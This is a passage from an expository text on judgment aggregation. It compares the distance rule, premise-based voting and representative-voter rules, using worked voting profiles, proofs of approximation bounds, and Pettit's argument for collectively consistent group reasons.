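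With these three propositions and an odd number of judges, the distance rule always returns a set that some judge holds. If the majority outcome is consistent, two of the majorities share a judge who must hold the whole outcome. If it is inconsistent, each of the three tied sets in the table must be held by at least one judge. This is not guaranteed for longer lists of propositions.

### Which majorities to overturn

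Lang and colleagues compare several ways to repair a contradictory majority outcome, using a 17-voter profile. Here it is with invented subject matter. A panel investigates a factory fire, and its members split into three camps:

| | Valve and alarm both failed | Valve and pump both failed | Operator made a mistake | Valve failed and operator made a mistake | Fire crew came late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
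| 6 members | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 members | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 members | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes votes | 10 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The majorities find that the valve failed and that the operator made a mistake, but deny that both things happened.

**The distance rule** overturns the 11–6 vote against "both", which adds five disagreements. The group's answer is (1,1,1,1,1), the view of the six-member camp.

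**The Slater rule** returns the consistent set J that minimizes the distance d(J, M) to the majority outcome M. It therefore counts how many majorities J overturns and ignores their size. Here (1,1,1,1,1) and (1,1,0,0,1) tie because each overturns one majority, even though one of those majorities is 11–6 and the other 13–4. Miller and Osherson, who studied several distance-based methods in 2009, call this one "endpoint".

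**The ranked agenda rule** accepts answers in order of support, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. It first accepts that the operator made a mistake (13 votes), then that "both" is false (11 votes). Together these imply that the valve didn't fail, so the rule rejects the first two propositions, despite their ten votes each. It returns (0,0,1,0,1), which no member holds. This answer overturns two 10–7 majorities, which adds six disagreements, one more than the distance rule's choice adds.

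A rule that ignores the size of majorities can give odd results. In an example from Endriss, a conclusion is true if p is true, if q₁ and q₂ are both true, or if r₁, r₂ and r₃ are all true. Of these premises, one judge accepts only p, ten accept only the two q's and ten accept only the three r's. All 21 accept the conclusion, but a majority rejects each premise. The list contains the conclusion twice in different words, so rejecting it would overturn two majorities. The Slater rule selects the view of the single judge who accepts p, because that overturns only one majority, of 20 to 1. The distance rule instead accepts the two q's, which overturns two majorities of 11 to 10.

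In their 2011 talk slides *Majority Rule*, Nehring and Pivato give a simpler example, a voting cycle in which 70% of a group prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 55% prefer c to a. The rankings abc, bca and cab each overturn one of these majorities, so the Slater rule gives a three-way tie. The distance rule and the ranked agenda rule both choose abc, which overturns only the smallest majority, the 55% who prefer c to a.

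Two other methods change the profile until its majorities are consistent. Miller and Osherson's "full" method changes as few individual answers as possible while keeping each member's answers consistent. In the fire inquiry, three of the seven members who blame only the operator would have to accept "valve failed and operator made a mistake", and the outcome would be (1,1,1,1,1). The Young rule leaves out as few members as possible. Leaving out three members of the six-member camp removes the contradiction but also turns the vote on the fire crew into a 7–7 tie, though nothing links the fire crew to the valve or the operator.

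That side effect seems hard to defend. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, propose a weaker form of independence that excludes it. Their condition requires that if the list splits into groups of propositions with no links between them, the answers for each group depend only on the votes on that group's propositions. The distance rule, the Slater rule, the ranked agenda rule and the "full" method all satisfy it.

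Much of this work began in computer science, where researchers used distances to merge conflicting sets of beliefs. Pigozzi was among those who brought the approach to judgment aggregation. Instead of adding up the distances, the group could minimize the largest distance to any one member. This protects outliers but can override a large majority. If 100 members answer yes to four unconnected propositions and one member answers no to all of them, the group accepts two and rejects two.

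The taxonomy by Lang and colleagues includes these properties:

| Rule | Follows the majorities when they are consistent | Never overrules a unanimous answer | If two groups reach the same answer, so do they together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slater rule | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked agenda rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Young rule (fewest members left out) | Yes | Yes | No |
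| "Full" (fewest answers changed) | Yes | No | No |
| Smallest maximum distance | No | No | No |

The ranked agenda rule never overrules a unanimous answer. It accepts unanimous answers before any others, and these can't conflict with one another because every member holds them all.

The distance rule's "no" in that column is surprising, but a variation on one of the taxonomy's examples shows how it happens. Three members of a town council all want a four-day festival. The first wants a concert in the park every day, the second wants one in the square every day, and the third wants no concerts. For each day, the council votes on three propositions: a concert in the park, a concert in the square, and "if there is a festival, there is a concert that day". Majorities reject both concerts but accept the conditional, which contradicts the unanimous vote for a festival.

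If the council keeps the festival, it has to overturn at least one 2–1 majority for each of the four days, which adds at least four disagreements. Canceling the festival adds only three, because without a festival all four conditionals are true. So under the distance rule, the council cancels a festival that everybody wants and adopts a set of judgments that nobody holds. With three days the two options would tie. The rule gives every proposition the same weight, so a long list of minor ones can outweigh an important one that everybody agrees on.

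### An argument for the distance rule

The strongest theoretical argument for the distance rule is a theorem in Nehring and Pivato (2018), *The median rule in judgement aggregation*. It shows that the distance rule is the only rule that meets three conditions.

The first condition, which Nehring and Pivato develop in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (2019), is based on the idea that smaller majorities must yield to larger ones. For any threshold, such as 60%, we can count how many majorities of at least that size each consistent set respects. If one set respects at least as many as another at every threshold and more at some, the group must not adopt the other. This leaves only abc in the voting cycle, but it doesn't settle the fire inquiry. There, the distance rule's choice respects four of the five majorities but not the 11–6 one, while the ranked agenda rule's choice respects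 only three, including the 11–6 one. The theorem uses a stronger version, which requires the group's answers to pass the same test when several separate decisions of the same kind are treated as one large decision.

The second condition, continuity, prevents a very slight shift in opinions from changing the answer unless there was already a tie. The rules that satisfy both conditions score each majority by its size and add up the scores. Some give large majorities extra weight, so a unanimous vote might count for more than several narrow majorities combined.

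The third condition, reinforcement, eliminates all of them except the distance rule. It requires that if two separate groups reach the same answer, they also reach it when they merge. The distance rule satisfies it because an answer's total distance in the merged group is the sum of its totals in the two groups. If J has the smallest total in both groups, it also has the smallest total in the merged group.

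The theorem also requires that no fixed equation links the vote totals. Rankings and the judges' case both meet this condition. If every member must choose exactly one of three projects, the votes for the three always add up to the size of the group, so the theorem doesn't apply. For rankings, Young and Levenglick had already characterized the rule in 1978, using reinforcement, equal treatment of the options and a condition that the group follow consistent majorities. Their proof relied on the symmetry of rankings, which most lists of propositions lack.

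How convincing this is depends on whether the group wants a compromise or the most plausible view, a distinction Nehring and Pivato draw. For a compromise, the distance to each member measures how much that member has to give up, and reinforcement is natural. If an answer requires the least compromise from each half of the group, it requires the least from the whole. When the group wants the most plausible view, the members' judgments are evidence about the facts. One half of the group might be unanimous on a proposition while the other half is almost evenly split. Together they give a clear but not overwhelming majority, which is different evidence from either half's and may reasonably support another answer. Nehring and Pivato admit that reinforcement is less compelling here. They offer another argument for this case, that a given shift of opinion in one part of the group should count the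 same way whatever the rest of the group thinks.

### How hard the distance rule is to compute

A court with three propositions has at most eight sets of judgments to check. But the number grows quickly with more options to rank. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and fifteen in more than a trillion.

Endriss reports the exact difficulty of the distance rule, which he and colleagues established in 2012. Deciding whether some winning set under the rule contains a given list of answers is complete for a class called Θ₂ᵖ, meaning that the problem is in the class and at least as hard as everything else in it. The class consists of the problems a computer could solve in polynomial time with an oracle that instantly answers NP-complete questions, where the number of questions grows at most logarithmically with the size of the problem. Allowing polynomially many questions, all asked at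 once, gives the same class. Since the class contains all of NP, no polynomial-time method for the distance rule exists unless P equals NP.

This worst-case result has little bearing on a committee with a dozen propositions, but it matters for long lists of propositions with complicated links. Majority voting and other quota rules need only a count of the votes.

### Voting on the premises

Premise-based voting avoids the search. The group divides its propositions into premises and conclusions, takes a majority vote on each premise and deduces the conclusions. In the contract case, this makes the defendant liable. Under *conclusion-based voting*, the court votes only on the verdict. This clears the defendant, and the court takes no position on the contract or the breach.

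Endriss gives conditions under which premise-based voting by an odd number of members always produces a complete and consistent set of judgments. The premises must be the basic propositions, meaning those not built out of others, and the group must vote on every basic proposition that appears in a conclusion. Basic propositions can't contradict each other, and the group's judgments on them determine its judgments on everything else. Computing the result takes polynomial time.

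It isn't always clear which propositions are the premises. Grossi and Pigozzi describe three presidents who must judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether to accept the principle that they should act if and only if it has the weapons. Their answers, in that order and with 1 for yes, are (1,1,1), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Two of them deny that the country has weapons, two favor action, and two accept the principle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the presidents vote on the weapons and the principle first, they must conclude that they shouldn't act. If they vote on the action and the principle first, they must conclude that the country has weapons, though two of the three believe it doesn't.

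### When everybody rejects the verdict

Premise-based voting can overrule a unanimous group. Grossi and Pigozzi give Klaus Nehring's example, which he calls the Paretian dilemma. In it, a court must award damages exactly when the defendant had a duty of care, the defendant was negligent, and the negligence caused harm.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
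| Negligence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Causation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Damages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the court orders the defendant to pay damages, though all three judges think none are owed. The judges' votes are the museum ballots with a conclusion added, and the court's answer, (1,1,1,1), is consistent even though no judge holds it.

Changing the voting rule for the premises won't remove the problem. Nehring proved that if a rule satisfies independence and monotonicity on the premises and never overrules a unanimous conclusion, it must be a dictatorship. Mongin independently proved a similar theorem for sufficiently rich lists of propositions.

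The distance rule instead denies damages here, because awarding them would overturn a 3–0 vote, while rejecting one premise overturns a 2–1 vote. There is a three-way tie over which premise to reject. Nehring and Pivato also consider a weighted distance rule, in which some propositions count for more than others. Premise-based voting is one extreme, with nearly all the weight on the premises, and conclusion-based voting is close to the other. If each premise counts λ times as much as the verdict, rejecting a premise adds λ to the total distance and overturning the unanimous verdict adds 3, so the court awards damages only if λ is more than 3. In the contract case, where the verdict was 2–1, it finds the defendant liable if λ is more than 1. A court that gave each premise twice the weight of the verdict would therefore find the defendant liable in the contract case but deny damages in this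 one.

The main defense of the premise-based court is that it can give reasons for its verdict, with a majority behind every step. The judges all reject damages, but they disagree about why. Judge 1 thinks the negligence caused no harm, judge 2 thinks there was no duty, and judge 3 thinks there was no negligence. If the plaintiff asked a conclusion-based court which part of the claim failed, it could not give an answer that a majority accepts, because only one judge accepts each possible answer.

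Nehring adds that the unanimous verdict may carry no information beyond the judges' answers on the premises. If the premises are epistemically independent, so that learning about one is no guide to the others, those answers already contain everything the judges know that bears on the case, and each verdict is only what one judge deduced from their own answers. Nehring thinks the group can then rightly overrule a unanimous conclusion. This is also an argument about accuracy, so its strength depends on how reliable the majorities on the premises are.

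The defense is weaker when members are deciding about their own interests. Nehring argues that a unanimous conclusion should stand when members share a self-interest in the outcome, but can be overridden when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. The worker-owners deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety guard cast the same ballots as these judges, and all of them opposed the sacrifice. Premise-based voting would have made them give up the pay rise anyway, so by Nehring's test they would have been right to vote on the conclusion.

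## How can a rule adopt one member's whole answer, and what does that cost?

The distance rule requires specifying in advance which sets are consistent, and premise-based voting requires specifying which propositions are the premises. A representative-voter rule requires neither, because it copies a set that some member submitted, and that set is consistent if every member's is.

### Why no other rule is safe for every constraint

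A rule takes a list of yes/no ballots and returns one set of answers. It respects a constraint if its answer obeys the constraint whenever all the ballots do. In *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation*, Grandi and Endriss (2013) proved that the rules that respect every possible constraint are exactly those that always return one of the submitted ballots.

A rule that always copies some member's whole answer respects every constraint that all the members obey, because the copied answer obeys it too. No other rule does this. If a rule ever returns a set that nobody submitted, it breaks the constraint that allows only the sets submitted on that occasion, which every member obeys.

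That constraint may look contrived, but Grandi and Endriss use a milder version in their proof. For each member, they choose one proposition on which the group's answer differs from that member's ballot. An answer satisfies the constraint if it matches at least one member's ballot on the proposition chosen for that member. Every ballot therefore satisfies it, and the group's answer does not. In the museum vote, the majority outcome (1,1,1) differs from member 1's ballot on the metro, from member 2's on the school and from member 3's on the museum. The constraint is then "no metro, or no school, or no museum", which is the budget for at most two projects.

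The distance rule never returns an inconsistent set, but it is not a counterexample to the theorem, because the theorem covers only rules whose sole input is the ballots. The distance rule also takes the constraint as an input. Given the same three ballots, it funds all three projects without the budget limit and only two with it.

Such rules are useful when a group can't settle the constraint beforehand, or when members disagree about it. In *Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints* (2011), Grandi and Endriss call a vote's result contestable if it breaks some constraint that every ballot obeys. Suppose a council funds all three projects by majority and then learns that the town has only two building sites. Each member could truthfully say that their own plan would have worked. Under a representative-voter rule, the chosen plan might still prove impossible, but at least one member would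 have proposed it.

The guarantee also assumes that the members and the group face the same constraint. Endriss (2018) separates the constraints that individuals satisfy from those that the collective decision must meet. If the council asks its members which projects they would like, whatever the cost, all of them may name all three. Copying any member's answer would then exceed the budget.

### A "dictator" who changes with the votes

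Grandi and Endriss call these rules "generalised dictatorships". Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) had already called them "rolling dictatorships" in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*. Each such rule is defined by a function g that maps each profile to a member, whose ballot the group adopts.

The name is misleading because g can depend on everybody's vote, whereas under a dictatorship only the dictator's vote matters. If g names the member whose ballot is closest to all the others, each voter helps to decide whom the group copies. Grandi and Endriss remark in the 2011 paper that in large electorates the result often matches the ballot of a "median" voter, a different one each time. Aligned judges who vote by majority also copy one member, since the group's answer is always the middle judge's.

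Still, the class contains some terrible rules, including ordinary dictatorships and a rule that copies whichever member disagrees most with everybody else. All of its rules give consistent answers, and none can overrule a unanimous answer, because the group always copies one of its members. By contrast, the distance rule can cancel a festival that the whole council wants, and premise-based voting can award damages that every judge opposes.

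### Whom to copy

The 41 voters who divided unequally among three ballots, with (1,1,1) as their majority outcome, show how the main rules work.

| Ballot | Voters | Total disagreements with all voters | Differences from (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,1) | 20 | 42 | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | 10 | 62 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 11 | 60 | 1 |

The *average-voter rule* adds up each ballot's Hamming distances to all the ballots and copies the ballot with the smallest total. The vote counts are enough to compute each total. The ballot (0,1,1) disagrees with the 21 voters who want the first project, the 10 who reject the second and the 11 who reject the third, so its total is 42. The rule's name comes from an equivalent description, in which the group copies the ballot nearest to the list of average answers.

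The *majority-voter rule* copies the ballot that differs from the majority outcome on the fewest propositions. Here all three ballots tie, because each differs from the majority outcome (1,1,1) on one proposition.

The global plurality rule of Dietrich and List, which Endriss calls the *plurality-voter rule*, copies the most common ballot, (0,1,1). Endriss also describes a *ranked-voter rule*, which decides the propositions in order of majority size, largest first, but always returns one of the submitted ballots. The second project has the largest majority, and a yes on it rules out (1,0,1). A yes on the third then rules out (1,1,0), so this rule also returns (0,1,1), rejecting the first project even though it had a majority of one.

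Holistic majority voting accepts a set of judgments only if a majority holds the whole set. It gives these voters no complete answer, because the largest camp is one vote short of a majority. However, *A non-proposition-wise variant of majority voting for aggregating judgments* shows that the method satisfies independence. Requiring it to always give a complete answer leads to impossibility results much like those for proposition-wise rules.

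The average-voter rule's total of 42 is only one more than that of (1,1,1), and it is the lowest available if the budget excludes (1,1,1). Endriss and Grandi also point to a practical advantage. The rule compares only three ballots, all known to be consistent, while the distance rule might have to consider all eight combinations.

### When the average voter and the majority voter differ

The two distance-based ways of choosing a member can give very different results. In Endriss and Grandi's second example, 23 voters answer five questions:

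| Ballot | Voters | Total disagreements with all voters | Differences from the majority outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,1,1,1) | 1 | 50 | 4 |
| (1,0,0,0,0) | 2 | 65 | 1 |
| (0,1,1,0,0) | 10 | 48 | 2 |
| (0,0,0,1,1) | 10 | 48 | 2 |

The majority rejects all five propositions, the first by 21 votes to 2 and the others by 12 to 11. Nobody submitted the resulting answer, (0,0,0,0,0), which has 46 disagreements with the members' individual votes.

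The majority-voter rule copies the ballot of the two voters who accept only the first proposition, because it differs from the majority outcome on just one proposition. But that difference overturns a 21–2 majority, which adds 19 disagreements and brings the total to 65. The average-voter rule returns a tie between the ballots of the two large camps. Each overturns two 12–11 majorities, which adds one disagreement per majority and brings the total to 48.

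Like the Slater rule, the majority-voter rule has the weakness of counting overturned majorities without regard to their size. The average-voter rule corresponds to the distance rule in the same way. The example with 23 voters shows that the average-voter rule doesn't always pick the ballot nearest to the majority outcome, although Grandi and Endriss's 2011 paper, which introduced the rule under another name, stated that it does.

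### At most twice the disagreement

For a group of any size, the average voter's total distance is at most twice the smallest total distance of any consistent set. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, by which the distance between two sets is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

Let A be the best consistent set, whether or not anybody holds it, and let D be its total distance to the n ballots B₁, …, Bₙ. For any voter k and any voter i,

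d(Bₖ, Bᵢ) ≤ d(Bₖ, A) + d(A, Bᵢ).

Summing over all i shows that voter k's total distance is at most n·d(Bₖ, A) + D. The distances d(Bₖ, A) add up to D, so the average of n·d(Bₖ, A) over all n voters is also D. The average ballot therefore has a total of at most 2D, and so does the ballot with the smallest total.

By the same argument, if the group copied the ballot of a randomly chosen voter, the expected total would also be at most 2D.

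The majority-voter rule has the same limit, for a different reason. Suppose its chosen ballot C is at distance k from the majority outcome M. No ballot is closer to M than that, so every voter i is at least k away from it. Hence

d(C, Bᵢ) ≤ k + d(M, Bᵢ) ≤ 2·d(M, Bᵢ)

for every voter. Summing over the voters gives at most twice the total of M, and M has the smallest total of any set. A constraint can only remove candidates and so raise the best achievable total, while the ballots remain available, which means the limit holds under any constraint. Endriss and Grandi also show that both rules always do strictly better than twice the optimum, unless the optimum is zero.

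The first proof doesn't depend on yes/no answers, so it also covers numbers. For the three experts who forecast productivity, employment and GDP, we can measure disagreement by differences between logarithms, so that a 10% gap counts the same for each quantity. The experts' total disagreements are then about 1.07, 1.70 and 0.99. The panel would copy expert 3, who has the lowest total, and its forecast would satisfy the GDP formula. Choosing the most common forecast wouldn't help, since all three are different.

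### Why no rule of this kind can guarantee less

Suppose there are as many voters as propositions, and each voter approves only one, a different one each time. With five voters:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

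Rejecting everything disagrees with each voter once, for a total of 5. Any ballot disagrees twice with each of the other four voters, for a total of 8. With n voters the totals are n and 2(n−1), so the ratio of the second to the first is 1.6 for five voters and 1.98 for a hundred. The ratio is the same whichever voter the group copies, so no representative-voter rule can guarantee a fixed ratio below 2.

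That example needs many propositions. For m propositions, Endriss reports a lower limit of 2(m−1)/m for the average-voter rule, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Let x₁, …, xₘ be the shares of voters on the losing side of each proposition, let X be their sum, and let S be the sum of their squares. The majority outcome has nX disagreements with the voters in total. Two voters picked at random disagree on proposition j with probability 2xⱼ(1−xⱼ), so the average ballot has 2n(X − S) disagreements, which is 2(1 − S/X) times the majority's total. If nobody holds the majority outcome, every voter is on the losing side at least once, so X is at least 1. Since S is at least X²/m, S/X is at least X/m and therefore at least 1/m, so the ratio is at most 2(1 − 1/m). If somebody does hold the majority outcome, the average-voter rule copies it and the ratio is 1.

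With three propositions, the average-voter rule's answer has at most 4/3 as many total disagreements with the members' ballots as the answer with the fewest. The museum vote reaches this limit, since each member's ballot has 4 disagreements and (1,1,1) has 3.

Endriss and Grandi's paper also states this sharper limit for the majority-voter rule, but Endriss's talk leaves that claim out. The 41-voter example shows why, since all three ballots tie under the majority-voter rule and an unlucky tie-break gives (1,0,1), whose 62 disagreements are about 1.5 times the optimum.

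### How far off the most common ballot can be

Choosing the most common ballot comes with no such guarantee. Endriss gives a family of profiles in which this rule does worse as the group grows. In one of them, 12 voters answer 100 questions. Ten voters each say no to a different one of the first ten questions and yes to everything else. The other two voters say yes to the first ten questions and no to the remaining 90.

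| Group answer | Total disagreements |
|---|---|
| Yes to everything (the majority outcome) | 190 |
| The ballot of one of the ten | 200 |
| The ballot that two voters share | 910 |

Only the last ballot appears twice, so the plurality-voter rule copies it, although the other ten of the twelve voters each disagree with it on 91 of the 100 questions. The ranked-voter rule picks the same ballot. It starts with the first ten questions, which have the largest majorities (11 to 1), and only the two voters who cast that ballot say yes to all ten.

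With n voters and enough questions, the ratio approaches (n−2)/2. An ordinary dictatorship can do worse, with a ratio of n−1 when the dictator disagrees with everyone else on every question. No representative-voter rule can have a higher ratio.

According to Endriss, when there are fewer questions than voters, the possible damage grows with the number of questions, m, instead. Under the ranked-voter rule, total disagreement is at most m times the optimum. The rule copies the majority outcome if some voter holds it. If nobody does, every voter disagrees with the majority outcome at least once, and no voter can disagree with the chosen ballot more than m times. The possible damage is much smaller for a committee with three questions than for the twelve voters.

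### Speed, and merging two groups

Both distance-based rules are easy to compute, unlike the distance rule itself. The majority-voter rule requires counting the votes on m propositions and comparing each of the n ballots with the result, which takes time proportional to mn. The average-voter rule uses the vote totals, not just the winners. These totals have more digits as the group grows, so the time is proportional to mn·log n.

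For rankings, other methods come closer to the optimum. Endriss and Grandi cite a randomized method by Ailon and colleagues with an approximation ratio of 11/7, and one by Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy that gets as close as the user likes in polynomial time. Endriss and Grandi prefer their own rules for human voters partly because they are easier to explain.

The average-voter rule also satisfies a form of reinforcement. If two groups submit the same set of distinct ballots and share a winner, then the winners of the merged group are exactly the shared winners, for the same reason as with the distance rule. The sets must match because merging would otherwise add candidates that at least one group didn't have.

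The majority-voter rule fails this test in an example with two groups of 12:

| Ballot | First group | Second group | Merged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1,1,0,0,0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0,1,1,1,0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (0,1,1,0,1) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (1,0,1,1,0) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| (1,0,1,0,1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Majority outcome | (1,1,1,1,0) | (1,1,1,0,1) | (1,1,1,0,0) |

In each group, three ballots tie for the win at one step from the majority outcome, and only (1,1,1,1,1) wins in both. After the merger, (1,1,1,1,1) is two steps from the majority outcome, and the winner is (1,1,0,0,0), which won in neither group. This winner rejects the third proposition, which 20 of the 24 voters accept. It has 60 total disagreements with the voters, against 48 for (1,1,1,1,1), so the average-voter rule would choose (1,1,1,1,1).

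### The loss of independence

The museum vote showed that copying the most common ballot violates independence, and the average-voter rule violates it too. Suppose that ten of the 20 voters with the ballot (0,1,1) turn against the third project and switch to (0,1,0). The majority outcome becomes (1,1,0), which 11 people hold, so the average-voter rule selects it and the first project is funded, although no one changed their vote on that project.

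If members may submit any combination of answers to three or more propositions, every representative-voter rule that satisfies independence is a dictatorship, however it chooses the member. Such a rule's answer meets any constraint that all the ballots meet, including the one that turns the answers to three propositions into a ranking of three options. By the canonical theorem, one member therefore dictates those three answers when all ballots are rankings. Rankings allow every pattern of yes and no votes on a single proposition, so under independence that member dictates the three answers for all other ballots too. Triples of propositions overlap, so the same member dictates every answer. The argument doesn't apply to two propositions with an odd number of members, where majority voting satisfies independence and always matches some member's ballot.

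The same theorem also applies in the philosophy of language. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) replaces voters with perspectives on a vague language, such as different cutoffs for "tall". If every sentence must be either true or false, whatever all perspectives agree on must be true, and each sentence's truth depends only on which perspectives accept that sentence, then one fixed perspective is correct, even if nobody knows which.

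Dietrich and List defend independence as normal committee practice and as a safeguard against strategic voting. One reply is that, when the propositions are tightly connected, the alternatives to a copying rule violate independence too. A court that wants complete and consistent findings can't have independence without a dictator or an oligarchy, so the distance rule violates it there just as a copying rule does.

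That reply doesn't work for a museum, a school and a metro with no budget limit, because majority voting is consistent there, and so is the distance rule, which treats each project separately. A group can limit the damage by splitting its list into unconnected topics and adopting one member's answers on each. The combined answers are still consistent, but they may come from different people, so possibly no member holds all of them.

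### How the questions are worded

Which member's answer the group adopts can also depend on how the group phrases its questions. Cariani and colleagues adapt a 1991 debate about moving the German parliament and government from Bonn to Berlin. In their version, one member of a three-person committee wants to move both, one wants to move only the parliament, and one wants to move only the government.

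If the committee asks "move the parliament?" and "move the government?", the three ballots are (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). The first differs from each of the others on only one question, so the average-voter rule adopts it and both institutions move. The committee could equally ask "move the parliament?" and "keep them in the same city?". The same three opinions then give the ballots (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0). The second ballot now differs from each of the others on only one question, so the rule adopts it and only the parliament moves.

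Premise-based voting also changes its answer when the wording changes. Cariani and colleagues argue that a good rule shouldn't, at least when no wording is clearly the right one, because otherwise whoever chooses the wording could control the result. Counting identical ballots avoids the problem, since identical ballots stay identical after any rewording, but here it produces a three-way tie.

Cariani and colleagues show that a rule unaffected by wording generally can't treat all members alike if it must always give a complete answer. When two members submit different ballots, a suitable rewording swaps them, so nothing about the ballots can favor either one, and the group must choose by who submitted them. Cariani and colleagues suggest letting the group leave some questions undecided.

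### Compromises that nobody submitted

A representative-voter rule can't choose a compromise that no voter proposed. In the vote where each person approves a different project, the group must fund one voter's favorite, even though rejecting all the projects would produce little more than half as many disagreements with the voters' ballots. If one panelist expects 25 million workers and another expects 39 million, the panel can't answer 32 million unless another panelist gave that estimate.

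The factor of two limits this loss, which often disappears in large groups. The average-voter rule returns the distance rule's answer whenever some member holds it, and with many voters and few questions someone usually does. In the Los Angeles County vote on three environmental bonds, each of the eight possible ballots was cast by at least one voter, so requiring the group's answer to match a voter's ballot ruled out no answer.

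The loss also depends on the purpose of the vote. If the voters who each want a different project have already agreed to fund exactly one, they can't reject everything, and every ballot is as good as the best consistent set. When the group may choose any combination, members can also add compromises to the list, but somebody has to vote for a plan that isn't their favorite.

### When a few people's ballot becomes everybody's

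The member whose answer the group adopts may have few supporters or none. Suppose that ten voters submit (1,1,0,0), ten submit (0,0,1,1), and one submits (1,1,1,1). The average-voter rule picks the single voter's ballot, which has 40 total disagreements with the other ballots, compared with 42 for a ballot from either camp. The other twenty voters might object that the group has adopted the complete program of someone outside both camps.

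The objection is weak in this case. Each proposition passes by 11 to 10, so majority voting would give the same result, and everyone in both camps gets two of the four answers they wanted. The lone voter has no special power either, because the other twenty ballots put that ballot in the middle.

The majority-voter rule is harder to defend when it copies two voters out of 23 on a question they lost 21 to 2. The average-voter rule can also choose an answer that would lose a final vote, as in Anscombe's five-voter example, where it copies the two voters who hold the majority outcome. Holistic majority voting rules out such answers, but with these five voters it gives no complete answer.

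In Los Angeles County, the average-voter rule would have returned the majority outcome on the environmental bonds, which only one voter in 17 chose. The most common ballot, cast by one voter in four, approved all three bonds. If the county's voters had objected to adopting such a rare ballot, they could have copied the most common one instead. Among those who answered all three questions, this would have raised the total number of disagreements by only 1.7%. For the 12 voters with 100 questions, however, copying the most common ballot produced nearly five times the minimum number of disagreements.

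## Which method serves a group better?

A group may want more from its answer than a close fit with the members' ballots. It may have to defend the answer to outsiders, it needs members to vote honestly, and if the questions have right answers, it wants to find them. No method is best for all of these goals.

### Reasons

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), Philip Pettit argues that a group should hold a set of judgments it can defend as a whole. He starts from the ideal of deliberative democracy, in which members reason together in open dialogue before they vote. The ideal doesn't specify whether the members or the group must be reasonable. Under what Pettit calls individualising reason, members each form a consistent view and then vote on every proposition. The group's answers then respond to the members on each proposition, but they may contradict one another.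 Under what he calls collectivising reason, the group requires its own answers to fit together, which prevents the contradiction, but it may have to adopt a conclusion that most members reject.

Pettit prefers the second approach wherever it is feasible because he holds the republican view that people are free when nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their lives. A government has to tax and punish, but its power is less arbitrary if people can ask for its reasons and challenge them. They can do that only with a body that stands by what it has accepted. Pettit calls such a body "conversable" and gives the example of a person deciding whether to buy a Volvo. The person's economic side wants a car but finds a Volvo too expensive. The ecological side wants no car but thinks a Volvo is the best one, and the social side wants a car and thinks it should be a Volvo. If each side voted on the purchase,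 the answer would be no. But the person would also accept, by two sides to one, that they should have a car and that a Volvo is the best choice. Nobody could reason with a person who decided this way.

The members could answer for the decision instead, as judges do when they publish separate opinions. Pettit objects that the group outlasts its members and is often too large for outsiders to question them all. He also points out that when members vote on the conclusion, the result depends on how far the majorities for the premises overlap, and the overlap isn't a reason for or against anything.

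The strongest objection to Pettit's position is that it can give bad verdicts. Suppose a court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges think the appellant deserves a retrial, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so premise-based voting denies it. Pettit agrees that this looks wrong but replies that collectivising reason doesn't commit a group to premise-based voting. The court could keep the majority's conclusion and revise one of its findings on the grounds, or reject a ground only if the judges do so unanimously. On this reading, the distance rule also collectivises reason, since it returns only consistent sets of judgments and may overturn a premise to keep a conclusion.

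On the opposing view, members are owed a say on each proposition, and a group should not overrule the majority on one question because of how members voted on others. One version of this view supports conclusion-based voting. Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), describe it as a "minimal liberal" idea, under which the group decides only what to do and members keep their reasons private. People often agree on a policy for different reasons, and having to agree on official reasons would force an argument that the decision doesn't need.

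Pettit replies that a group's past decisions limit what it can consistently decide next, even if its members never agreed on their reasons, as with the party that voted on taxes and then on defense. This argument is persuasive for a party, a court or a committee that must apply set criteria. It is much weaker for a referendum, and Pettit concedes that a large electorate is unlikely to agree on which considerations should decide an issue.

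On Pettit's account, it doesn't matter whether any member holds the group's view, because the group itself has to answer for its judgments. A representative-voter rule meets the demand for consistency and gives the group a member who can explain how the whole set of judgments fits together. But the reasons it adopts may lack majority support. If the court in the contract case adopted judge 2's judgments, it would find no breach, although two of the three judges found one. Telling the plaintiff or defendant that judge 2 believes there was no breach would not explain why the court found none.

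Choosing a view that some member holds has practical advantages. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, point out that councils often vote on complete draft motions, each with its own reasons, and that splitting a motion into premises takes time. A public body may also refuse to accept a conclusion that few of its members support, and usually nobody can force it to. Having a member who holds the view therefore makes a decision easier to adopt and explain, but doesn't make it better justified.

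### When members have no reason to lie

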